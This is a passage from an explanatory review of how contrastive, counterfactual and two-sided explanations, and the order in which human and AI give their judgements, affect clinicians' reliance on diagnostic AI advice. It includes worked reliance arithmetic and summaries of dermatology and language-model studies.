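# Contrastive explanations and structured interaction protocols in clinical AI: effects on clinicians' decisions

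## What the AI shows, when it shows it, and how reliance is measured

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice on diagnosis or treatment. Many recent systems use machine learning models, such as image classifiers that estimate whether a skin lesion is malignant or large language models that answer questions about a written case. The advice is sometimes wrong, and for legal and ethical reasons a clinician still makes the final decision. How much patients benefit therefore depends on both the quality of the advice and how clinicians respond to it.

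*Do as AI say* (2021) found that physicians at every level of expertise often failed to dismiss an inaccurate diagnosis, whether they were told it came from an AI system or a human colleague. Researchers have proposed two kinds of remedy. One changes the display to show the clinician the case for an alternative diagnosis. The other changes the interaction protocol, the rules for what the human and the AI each do, in what order, and what information each gets about the other's judgement.

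### One patient, three arrangements

In an invented case, a 67-year-old man comes to an emergency department short of breath. He has a temperature of 37.9 °C, crackles at the base of both lungs, swollen ankles and shadowing on his chest X-ray. Blood tests show a slightly raised white cell count and a high level of natriuretic peptide, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. He has heart failure, but the software outputs a diagnosis of pneumonia.

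If the doctor opens the record and sees a single recommendation, pneumonia, supported by the fever, the white cells and the X-ray, she is getting a one-sided explanation, which gives reasons only for the AI's own recommendation. The screen doesn't mention the ankles or the hormone. The protocol is AI-first because she sees the output before she records a judgement. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza call this format "oracular" and regard it as typical of existing systems (*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, 2025).

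Now let the display set pneumonia against heart failure. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for favouring one answer over a named alternative: pneumonia rather than heart failure, because heart failure alone would not account for the fever. The alternative, heart failure, is the foil. A counterfactual explanation works differently, by stating what would have to change in the input for the output to change. For this patient it might read: with a temperature of 36.8 °C, the output would have been heart failure. (Software can find such statements by searching for small changes to the input that flip the output.)

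A two-sided explanation shows the case for each of two competing answers without recommending either. For example, it might list fever and white cell count for one diagnosis, and swollen ankles and a hormone level for the other. Fregosi and her co-authors have designed an experiment with medical students and clinicians using two versions of this idea, one in which a single system presents both diagnoses and one in which two separate systems present one each. They were still collecting data when they described the experiment.

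A human-first protocol can show the same information as an AI-first protocol, but later. The doctor examines the patient, records "heart failure", and only then sees the software's diagnosis of pneumonia and the reasons for it. She can keep or change her answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that users must think about a case before they can accept advice. Much of the dispute about order concerns anchoring, the pull of the first answer seen or given on later judgement. The doctor is likely to anchor on the software's diagnosis under an AI-first protocol and on her own under a human-first protocol.

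Under any arrangement, her final answer either matches the AI's (adherence) or differs from it (override). For this patient, adherence would be overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI advice. If the software had shown heart failure and she had insisted on pneumonia, that would have been underreliance, which means rejecting correct AI advice. All four terms describe behaviour, and an observer who knows the correct diagnosis can count instances of each.

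Other terms in the literature describe what may lie behind the behaviour. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own observations. Deference means giving the AI's judgement more weight than one's own, whether or not the AI is right. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a strict philosophical account of authority, on which an expert's word replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence rather than adding to it. Patients routinely treat doctors this way, often with good reason, so deference is not in itself a mistake. Trust is also an attitude, and it does not always match behaviour. A doctor short of time may follow software she distrusts, and one who trusts it may still reject its answer for a particular patient.

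### Why a final score hides overreliance

Counting correct final diagnoses can be a misleading way to compare the three arrangements. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a worked case. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of a set of two-way decisions, and people who cannot tell its good advice from its bad adhere to half of it. They are then right 50% of the time. One new type of explanation lowers adherence to 30% and another raises it to 90%, but both raise accuracy to 60%. With the first, people accept none of the wrong recommendations but reject more than half of the right ones. With the second, they accept every wrong recommendation, and the few they override are all correct.

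Adherence alone is also a poor guide to judgement. When most advice is right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores, even if their judgement hasn't improved. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised its measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on adherence did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The paper warns against interpreting the gain as evidence that participants became better at telling right advice from wrong.

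Splitting the results by whether the AI was right helps, but it doesn't show whether the advice changed the doctor's decision. Suppose the software wrongly suggests pneumonia for the breathless man, and the doctor's final answer is pneumonia. She may have thought of heart failure and changed her mind after seeing the advice, or she may have been going to say pneumonia anyway. These cases look identical in the records of an AI-first study, but they call for different remedies. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, add that the cases also differ ethically, because it matters whether the AI's advice led someone into an error or only matched one they would have made anyway. They propose recording the person's answer both before and after the advice, a procedure borrowed from older research on how people use human advisers.

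With a first answer on file, Schemmer and colleagues define two rates, both confined to cases where human and AI disagree and one of them is right:

- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all wrong first answers on which the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ all right first answers on which the AI was wrong.

Both rates run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. A doctor who always takes the advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance; one who never takes it scores the reverse. Relative self-reliance falls below 1 to the extent that overreliance replaced right answers with wrong ones. If the doctor first wrote "heart failure" for the breathless man, his case counts towards relative self-reliance. If she first wrote "pneumonia", it counts towards neither rate, because reliance cannot be inferred when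 the first answer and the advice agree (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025).

Older measures are still used alongside these. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to the AI's, and the weight of advice, which suits answers on a scale. If a clinician puts the chance of malignancy at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and moves to 60%, they have moved half the distance to the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Neither measure reflects whether the change brought the answer closer to the truth.

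The two rates can only be measured with a human-first protocol, which is itself one of the remedies being tested. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions involve no independent human judgement before the AI's output appears, and that people may anchor on the guess the experimenter made them write down. Researchers studying an AI-first design have to measure reliance indirectly, by assigning some clinicians to work without the AI and comparing the groups separately on cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. This comparison can show that wrong advice lowered accuracy across the group, but not which clinicians changed their minds.

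### A hundred cases

The arithmetic of the two rates explains much of the apparent contradiction in the experiments. Suppose a clinician and an AI each diagnose the same 100 patients. Both are right in 60 cases, only the clinician in 10, only the AI in 20, and neither in 10. Alone, the clinician is right in 70 cases and the AI in 80.

Now the clinician sees the advice after giving a first answer. Her relative AI reliance is 0.6 and her relative self-reliance is 0.7. She keeps the 60 answers that she and the AI both got right. She corrects her answer in 12 of the 20 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps it in 7 of the 10 where only she is right. This gives her 60 + 12 + 7 = 79 right answers, compared with 70 on her own and 80 for the AI alone. If she chose the right answer whenever either of them had it, she would get 90.

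Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the pair outperforms both the human and the AI, so a pair that scores 79 fails when the AI alone scores 80. This test is demanding, and where a clinician must make the decision anyway, the clinician's unaided score of 70 may be the more relevant comparison. The pair also can't always reach 90. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI's errors follow no pattern a human could detect, the best policy is to follow whichever party is right more often.

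Suppose a redesign makes the clinician more sceptical, so that her relative self-reliance rises to 0.9 and her relative AI reliance falls to 0.4. She now gives up one of her 10 right answers because of wrong advice, down from three, but corrects only 8 of the 20 errors that the AI could have caught. Her total is 60 + 8 + 9 = 77 correct decisions. Overreliance has fallen by two thirds, but patients are slightly worse off by a simple count of correct decisions.

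The example assumes that the final answer is right whenever the clinician's first answer and the AI's advice are both right, and wrong whenever both are wrong. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) provides real data for checking this. In the study, 223 dermatologists each classified 24 images of skin lesions before and after seeing AI advice, which the researchers had made wrong for 5 of the images. The paper reports the count for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer.

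| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What happened | Invented example (rates 0.6 and 0.7) | Küper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement kept | 60 | 2,847 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Agreed answer lost | 0 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong advice resisted | 7 | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | 3 | 82 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Error corrected | 12 | 139 |
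| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | 8 | 1,245 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Shared error rescued | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error kept | 10 | 543 |

The assumptions hold up well. The dermatologists abandoned 6 of the 2,853 right answers they shared with the AI and corrected 3 of the 546 shared errors, so the simple sum used above would miss their actual total by three decisions in 5,352. Their relative AI reliance was 10.04% and their relative self-reliance was 85.6%, both far from the invented rates. They had been told that the advice was about 80% accurate, but their accuracy rose only from about 64% unaided to about 65% after they saw it. Anyone who looked only for overreliance would have missed the larger problem, which was that the dermatologists rarely switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong.

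In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician was initially wrong and the model was right, physicians switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time (relative AI reliance). When the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time (relative self-reliance). The published counts imply that only the physician was right in about 6.5% of the 736 decisions and only the model in about 23%, which puts the model's own accuracy at 87.5%. With the model's help, the physicians were therefore more accurate than they had been unaided, but less accurate than the model alone.

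Those proportions also determine how much a more cautious design must gain to make up for what it loses. Cases where only the model was right were about three and a half times as common as cases where only the physician was right, so each point of relative AI reliance lost would have needed about three and a half points of relative self-reliance to keep accuracy the same. With a weaker AI, a smaller gain is enough. If the two middle groups of the invented example are swapped, so that only the clinician is right in 20 cases and only the AI in 10, the sceptical design leads by 82 correct decisions to 80. A protocol that helps with one system can therefore do harm with a better one, even if clinicians behave identically.

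A plain count also weights all errors equally, although some are more serious than others in medicine. The sceptical design saves two right answers but forgoes four corrections, so it scores 77 rather than 79. A hospital should still prefer it if it regards talking a doctor out of a correct cancer diagnosis as more than twice as bad as failing to correct a wrong one.

Higher relative AI reliance can come with lower relative self-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed only features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Chanda and colleagues found a starker trade-off when they grouped decisions by whether the physician judged that at least one cited source supported the model's answer. Relative AI reliance was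 76.9% with apparent support and 34.0% without it, while relative self-reliance was 34.8% with apparent support and 92.0% without it. The 34.8% figure rests on 23 decisions. Because the physicians rated the citations themselves, the comparison shows an association and cannot establish that the citations caused the difference.

Reported overreliance also depends on the denominator. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the two rates, and ten used an older measure that counts every acceptance of wrong advice, including cases where the person was already wrong. In the invented example, if a shared error means the same wrong diagnosis, the sceptical design cuts overreliance from 13 in 20 to 11 in 20 by the older measure and, for the same decisions, from 3 in 10 to 1 in 10 by the newer one.

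### What each kind of study can show

Vignette experiments give participants written cases and, usually, advice that the researchers composed. This lets researchers decide when the advice is wrong, which is the only way to be sure of having enough wrong advice to study. Chanda and colleagues used a model's real errors and could estimate relative self-reliance from only 48 of 736 decisions, which gave a wide 95% interval (51.0% to 78.4%). Schemmer and colleagues, whose participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, had an AI with 86% accuracy and chose reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Such frequent errors make an experiment less realistic. Participants who see that many may become warier than a clinician who sees one a week, and overall accuracy in the experiment is a poor guide to accuracy in use.

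The planned experiment by Fregosi and colleagues illustrates other weaknesses, most of which they acknowledge. Every participant sees five cases with a single recommendation and then five with two competing diagnoses, so the effect of practice could be mistaken for an effect of the display. Scoring each diagnosis as right or wrong gives no credit for a reasonable second choice. Participants also give only one diagnosis per case, after seeing the advice, so the experiment can compare accuracy between formats but cannot measure either of the two rates.

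Who takes part also matters. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) illustrates overreliance with a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms, but its participants were non-experts checking factual claims. Such studies can show how people in general handle explanations, but their numerical results do not apply to experienced specialists.

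In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same set of stored cases with and without the software, and the researchers know the correct answers. The results come closer to practice because the readers have real expertise and the mistakes are often the system's own. But the readers still work without a patient, a queue or any consequences. When a study records an answer, shows advice and then records a second answer, some of the improvement may come simply from thinking twice, as Chanda and colleagues concede. Separating that effect from the effect of the advice would require a group that reconsiders without advice.

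Randomisation alone does not solve the measurement problem. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) lists five outcomes: correctness of the leading diagnosis, correctness of the top five, a points score, confidence and time taken. These can show whether students do better with a language model, but they cannot separate errors the model induced from errors the students would have made unaided.

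Only field trials and observational studies in clinics provide evidence on what happens to patients and whether clinicians tolerate an extra step on a busy day, but these studies are usually poor at explaining their results. Routine records show whether the doctor's decision matched the software's, but seldom what the doctor thought beforehand. The true diagnosis may not be known until months later, or may be known only for patients sent for further tests. A hospital's override rate therefore counts good and bad overrides together.

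Interviews and surveys record reasons and objections that counting clinicians' answers would miss, such as a worry about who takes the blame, but they are weak evidence of behaviour. In Küper and colleagues' data, the dermatologists' stated trust in the system explained 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards its advice. Among the 57 acute-care clinicians who answered the survey in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), 79% agreed that overreliance on AI poses risks to patient outcomes, and the share who trusted AI fell from 75% for stable ward patients to 44% for the critically ill. Those answers show where clinicians expect to be careful, but experiments are needed to measure how often the same people would accept a wrong recommendation.

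## The theoretical case for contrast and for fixing the order of judgement

People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else. The case for contrastive explanation in AI starts from this observation, which comes from philosophy. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India, which a peasant may blame on drought and a World Health Organization official on the government's failure to store food. Both can be right because they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while the lack of stored food explains why India had one when other countries with the same drought did not.

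Lipton's rule is that an explanation of "why P rather than Q?" should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones did not, the syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of the disease. If both men had syphilis, it is still a cause of Smith's paresis but does not explain why only Smith developed it. The same rule applies to the breathless man whose software wrongly suggested pneumonia. The crackles in his lungs count towards pneumonia, but they cannot explain why the software chose it over heart failure, which also produces crackles. His fever can explain that choice, because heart failure does not usually cause fever. If the alternative were a blood clot in the lung, which can also cause a mild fever, the fever would explain less and the shadowing on the X-ray would explain more.

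Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research in philosophy and psychology, brought a stronger form of this idea to AI researchers. Lipton claims that many why-questions are contrastive, while Miller claims that explanations always answer "why P rather than Q?", even when the person asking leaves Q unsaid. Miller notes that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree, since they think people ask a plain "why P?" out of curiosity and a contrastive question when something surprises them. Philosophers are still divided, and Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes one camp that thinks all scientific explanations are contrastive, another that thinks none really is, and a third view that the two camps disagree only about words. Clinical software needs only the weaker claim that a doctor surprised by an output usually has another answer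 in mind, which Van Bouwel and Weber also accept.

Contrast also makes explanations shorter. Miller applies an argument of Lipton's to a program that classifies arthropods. To explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", the program need only point out the six legs, whereas a full explanation would also have to cover eyes, wings and stingers. Lipton adds that a complete list of causes would be little help to the owner of a car that belches black smoke, because many of those causes also keep the engine running. Asking why the car smokes rather than running normally singles out the fault.

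The word "counterfactual" is confusing here because some authors use it to mean the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which gives a formal model of contrast, calls "Why P rather than Q?" a counterfactual question. Miller uses "foil" for a different outcome (heart failure instead of pneumonia) and "counterfactual" for a different cause (a lower temperature). In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues note that the distinction matters when a system chooses among several answers but is less clear when there are only two. If a lesion can only be "malignant" or "benign", naming the foil adds no information.

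### Counterfactuals for an invented risk model

Software finds a counterfactual by solving an optimisation problem. Given a patient's data x, a model f and a target output Q, it looks for

x* = the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = Q

where d measures how far apart two sets of patient data are. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) turns the constraint into a penalty. The software minimises λ(f(x′) − Q)² + d(x, x′) and keeps raising λ until the output is close enough to the target. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the constrained version for a two-way classifier and add an optional requirement that x′ be plausible, for example by lying in a region where real cases are common.

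Take an invented model that estimates the risk that a patient will need intensive care from heart rate in beats per minute and blood lactate in millimoles per litre. (Lactate often rises when tissues are short of oxygen.)

score = −6 + lactate + 0.03 × heart rate

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

A patient with a lactate of 4 and a heart rate of 110 scores −6 + 4 + 3.3 = 1.3, which is a risk of about 79%. Suppose the software issues an alert at any risk above 50%, which corresponds to a score above 0. The risk would fall to 50% if only the lactate changed, to 2.7, or only the heart rate, to about 67. A lactate of 3.3 with a heart rate of 90 also gives 50%, as does every other pair for which lactate + 0.03 × heart rate equals 6.

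The choice of d determines which of these counterfactuals is closest. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* suggests dividing the change in each variable by that variable's typical spread (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. This measure tends to favour changes to only a few variables. If the spread in one hospital is 0.5 for lactate and 12 for heart rate, the lactate counterfactual is 1.3 ÷ 0.5 = 2.6 units away and the heart-rate counterfactual is 43.3 ÷ 12 = 3.6 units away, so the software reports lactate. In a hospital where the spreads are 0.3 and 15, the distances for the same patient and model are 4.3 and 2.9, so the software reports heart rate. A doctor who sees only one counterfactual could easily take it for the reason behind the alert, which is why the 2017 paper recommends offering several.

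The same paper also points out that the smallest change that flips an image classifier's output is often one people can barely see. A dermatologist would learn little from two pictures of a mole that look identical but have different labels.

The counterfactuals for the intensive-care model describe what would change its estimate, not how to treat the patient. A drug that slowed the patient's heart to 67 would lower the estimate to 50%, but it would not treat the cause of the fast heart rate, and it could be dangerous if that rate was keeping up his blood pressure. The 2017 paper states that its counterfactuals require no knowledge of cause and effect in the world. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) illustrates the distinction with an example in which the same action has different effects on whether a person is infected and whether a model classifies them as infected. According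 to *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), methods that recommend actions to people still typically aim to change only the prediction.

Karimi and colleagues give another reason that a counterfactual may not translate directly into an action, which is that changing one input usually changes others. In their example, a bank lends if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short, and the nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, which is enough to get the loan. Similarly, if giving fluids lowers the patient's lactate by 1 and also slows his heart by 10 beats, he reaches 50% at a lactate of 3.0, not 2.7. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting directly on a nearest counterfactual is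 guaranteed to work in general only if the changed inputs don't affect other inputs, a condition that rarely holds in the human body.

Counterfactuals are better suited to checking the model's output against the record. Suppose the doctor suspects that the heart rate of 110 is too high because a nurse measured it just after the patient walked to his bed. The counterfactual shows that the true rate would have to be as low as 67 to cancel the alert. Even at 80 the estimate would be 60%, so she can stop worrying about that reading and look at the lactate.

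### Where the foil comes from

A contrastive explanation is useful to a doctor only if it explains why the system chose its answer over the one she has in mind, called the foil. Miller notes that people are good at guessing one another's foils from context and tone, but software needs another way to identify them. It cannot avoid this problem by explaining why it gave answer P rather than "not P", because that would mean listing all the causes of P.

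The easiest foil to obtain is the model's own second choice, which requires no information about the user. Buçinca and colleagues object that this may not be the alternative a person would have considered. For the breathless man, the model's second choice might be bronchitis, and a convincing argument for pneumonia over bronchitis would not address heart failure. A foil would help most when the model has badly misread a patient, but this weakness is also worst then, because the model is likely to rank the true diagnosis low.

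Asking the clinician for her answer removes the need to guess it. It also makes the protocol human-first and adds a step, and Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people generally dislike getting AI support after they have decided. When the clinician and the AI give the same answer, there is no foil. If both wrongly say pneumonia, a system that contrasts its answer only with a different one from the clinician has nothing to contrast.

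Buçinca and colleagues propose predicting the answer a person would probably give and using it as the foil. In their system, one model chooses the best option, another predicts the average person's choice, a third component finds where the two differ, and a language model writes up the difference. They tested it online with 628 people on an exercise-recommendation task. Decision accuracy and learning did not differ significantly between predicted foils and foils that participants had entered themselves, but participants felt more competent and autonomous with the predicted ones. Predicted foils led to more learning than random foils, though the difference was only marginally significant. The experiment used one model of an average person for everybody. Clinicians would be harder to predict, since a first-year resident and a cardiologist would tend to make different mistakes with the breathless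 man.

The standard of care is a fourth candidate. Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Jacobs and others in which clinicians wanted explanations that compared the AI's suggestion with existing standards. A guideline is public and does not depend on the model or the user, and doctors may have to justify departing from it. Comparison with a guideline suits treatment decisions better than diagnosis, because treatment often has a default, while a diagnostic guideline may list tests to order without naming a likely diagnosis.

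### Evidence in place of a recommendation

A contrastive explanation makes a case for the AI's answer, whichever foil it uses. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) calls such explanations persuasive because they present evidence for the recommendation and against the alternatives but omit evidence that points the other way. In the pneumonia case, the explanation would cite the fever but omit the swollen ankles, which are a reason to doubt the recommendation.

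In Miller's proposal, Evaluative AI, the software no longer makes a recommendation, and the clinician decides for herself. She picks a hypothesis and the software sets out the evidence for and against it. She can then do the same for any other hypothesis, or compare two directly. Miller illustrates this with a prototype for skin lesions, which highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the software shows that the lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding count for that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

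The design follows a theory that experts use intuition to reach a few likely explanations, then test each against the evidence. Good experts, in this theory, look for evidence that would refute an explanation as well as evidence that would support it. According to Miller, a conventional AI explanation instead makes the doctor work out why the software produced its output, when she wanted to know what was wrong with the patient.

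Working versions exist. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes one that displays positive and negative evidence for different skin-cancer diagnoses. It scores the evidence by its weight, a standard statistical quantity that compares how probable a finding is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

weight of evidence = log(probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability if it is false)

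If 60% of breathless patients with heart failure had swollen ankles and 15% of other breathless patients did, the ratio would be 4 and the weight, its natural logarithm, would be about +1.4 in favour of heart failure. Unswollen ankles would have a ratio of 40 ÷ 85 and a weight of about −0.75. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a display based on these weights and found higher accuracy and less reliance than with recommendations, but slightly more underreliance.

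Miller intends Evaluative AI for decisions that have medium or high stakes, come up infrequently and leave time to explore, rather than for every decision. A difficult biopsy result fits this description better than one of dozens of chest X-rays read in a shift.

### The argument for a rival case

Contrastive explanations, two-sided displays and Evaluative AI differ in what they show, but the hope that they will reduce overreliance depends on the same chain of reasoning:

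1. People accept wrong advice because they do not evaluate it.
2. Seeing the case for a rival answer makes them evaluate it.
3. People who evaluate advice can tell when it is wrong.

All three claims have to hold. If clinicians evaluate advice more but cannot tell good advice from bad, they will abandon right answers along with wrong ones.

A fair amount of evidence supports the claim that people accept advice without evaluating it. Miller's 2023 paper cites experiments in which most participants did not engage with explanations, and one in which explanations with no useful information still left people believing they understood. But Miller concedes that these experiments used members of the public with little at stake. Overreliance may also have other causes. Some of the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one that they thought a cited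 source supported, so they had at least partly evaluated the advice. Accepting advice unchecked can also be sensible for a busy doctor whose software is usually right.

Presenting a rival case may not make people evaluate the options. Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. He answers that Evaluative AI gives them more control and fits the way they already reason, which is plausible but needs testing. The extra work is a more serious obstacle. A contrast is shorter than a complete explanation, but two cases take longer to read than one recommendation, and Miller expects decision-makers to like such designs less. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025), a clinical case study, also warns that Evaluative AI takes more effort and that people may prefer simple recommendations. A tired doctor given two arguments could read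 only the one that matches her first impression, and would then be more confident in an answer she had not tested.

The claim that evaluation separates right from wrong faces the strongest objection. A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any diagnosis that roughly fits the symptoms. In the "judicial" experiment planned by Fregosi and colleagues, the justifications for both diagnoses are designed to be persuasive. When the wrong argument reads as well as the right one, the doctor can't choose between them by how convincing they sound and has to rely on what she can check. She can check the chart for a fever, but judging whether heart failure could explain a temperature of 37.9 °C takes medical knowledge that a student may not have.

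A hypothetical example shows how accurately a clinician must choose between the answers in a two-sided display. Suppose an AI's first choice is right in 80 of 100 cases and one of its top two is right in 90. A clinician who accepts every first choice scores 80. Suppose she instead sees the case for each of the top two, without being told which the AI ranked first, and always picks one of them. To score 80, she must choose correctly in 80 of the 90 cases where the right answer is shown, or 89%. If she would score 70 unaided, she must choose correctly in 78% of those cases to do as well with the display. If the two arguments are so evenly matched that she can only guess, she will score about 45. Leaving out the recommendation removes a source of error, but it also hides which answer the AI rated more likely.

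In the remaining 10 cases the right answer isn't on the screen. The classic evidence on incomplete lists comes from experiments on fault trees that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978. A fault tree is a branching diagram of the ways something can fail, in this case the reasons a car might not start. The researchers removed major branches from the diagram and asked people how often the cause would fall under "all other problems". Estimates for that category should have risen by the full share of the missing branches, but they rose by much less, as though the shortened list were nearly complete. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

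Miller's skin-lesion prototype is open to this objection. Highlighting three diagnoses may well keep a doctor from fixating on one, but she could fixate on the three instead. If the model gives them a combined probability of 92% and its probabilities are accurate, the right answer is among the other four diagnoses for 80 of every 1,000 lesions. A doctor who chooses only among the three will get all 80 wrong, however carefully she compares the evidence. Adding a box marked "other" might not help much, since the people in the fault-tree experiments had one. Miller suggests that the software could report the uncertainty in its shortlist. In this example, that would at least let the doctor know that the list omits the right diagnosis for about one lesion in twelve.

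### Two opposed arguments about order

The argument against AI-first protocols is that a recommendation shapes what the doctor does after reading it. Having seen "pneumonia", she listens for crackles, finds them and does not check the man's ankles. Miller (2023) attributes many poor decisions to this kind of fixation, where people look for evidence for one hypothesis without considering others. An AI-first protocol also makes agreement less informative. If the doctor and the software reach pneumonia independently, their agreement is some evidence that it is correct. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong and the case deserves another look. Once the software's answer has influenced hers, some of those disagreements no longer occur.

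In human-first protocols, a doctor can fixate on her own idea instead. If she writes down "pneumonia" after two minutes with the patient and the software then suggests heart failure, she may look for reasons to reject the suggestion, especially because her first answer is on record. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues, who gave their own answer first, corrected only about 10% of the errors that the AI's advice could have put right. This fits the argument, but the study had no AI-first group, so they might have corrected just as few if the advice had come first. Timing also affects the examination, since a doctor who hears the suggestion of heart failure before she sees the patient can check his ankles for swelling while she is with him. If she hears it afterwards, she has to go back to check, which she may not do on a busy day.

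Both arguments rely on the same tendency, so theory alone cannot decide between them. In the earlier example of 100 invented patients, the clinician is right in 70 cases and the AI in 80. Here we assume that the first answer has equally strong influence in both protocols, so that it becomes the final answer in 70% of the cases where the two would disagree.

| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
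| Both right | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI right, final answer right | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Only the clinician right, final answer right | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Total right | 77 | 73 |

The human-first protocol cuts the number of right answers that clinicians abandon because of wrong advice from 7 to 3, but it produces fewer correct diagnoses overall. If the clinician is more accurate than the AI, so that the groups of 10 and 20 are swapped, human-first produces more correct diagnoses, 77 against 73. Real clinicians are less mechanical than this. They may be better at spotting a bad recommendation when they have already thought about the case, which would favour human-first, or a first answer may influence them more when it comes from a machine than when it is their own.

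Some designers look for a compromise between the two. Cognitive forcing can delay the recommendation, with or without asking the user for an answer first. Miller objects that the user still ends up with a recommendation to accept or reject. Evaluative AI starts from the clinician's own hypothesis and gives no verdict of its own. This prevents clinicians from anchoring on the software's verdict, but they can still anchor on their first idea, and the evidence against that idea has to be enough to change their minds.

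Rudolph's study of anaesthesiology residents, which Miller cites, suggests that this could work. Residents who fixated on an initial diagnosis did poorly, but those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The residents who made the best decisions quickly chose a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that an early answer does little harm if the doctor then tests it, and that a human-first protocol might work better if it showed her evidence against her diagnosis rather than a rival one. However, the residents who tested their diagnoses may already have been better doctors, so prompting the others to do the same might not have closed the gap.

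## Experiments with one-sided advice and explanations

To judge contrastive displays and human-first protocols, researchers must compare them with the usual arrangement, in which software recommends one answer and may give reasons for it. In most experiments on that arrangement, correct advice helped, but results vary on how much harm wrong advice does, and especially on whether medical training protects against it.

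### Skin images with four kinds of display

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments on skin diagnosis, one with 623 members of the public and one with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and the figures in that version may differ slightly from those in the preprint.

Each participant assessed 12 images and gave two answers for each. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four displays. The basic display showed only a classifier's prediction and its confidence. The others added a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to the prediction, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles both text and images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's prediction, right or wrong, and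 instructed it to explain that prediction, so the written explanations were one-sided by design.

The public had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a nevus, an ordinary mole. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 images, and average accuracy rose from 69.7% without it to 75.8% with it. The changes, in percentage points, depended heavily on whether the AI was right:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
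|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

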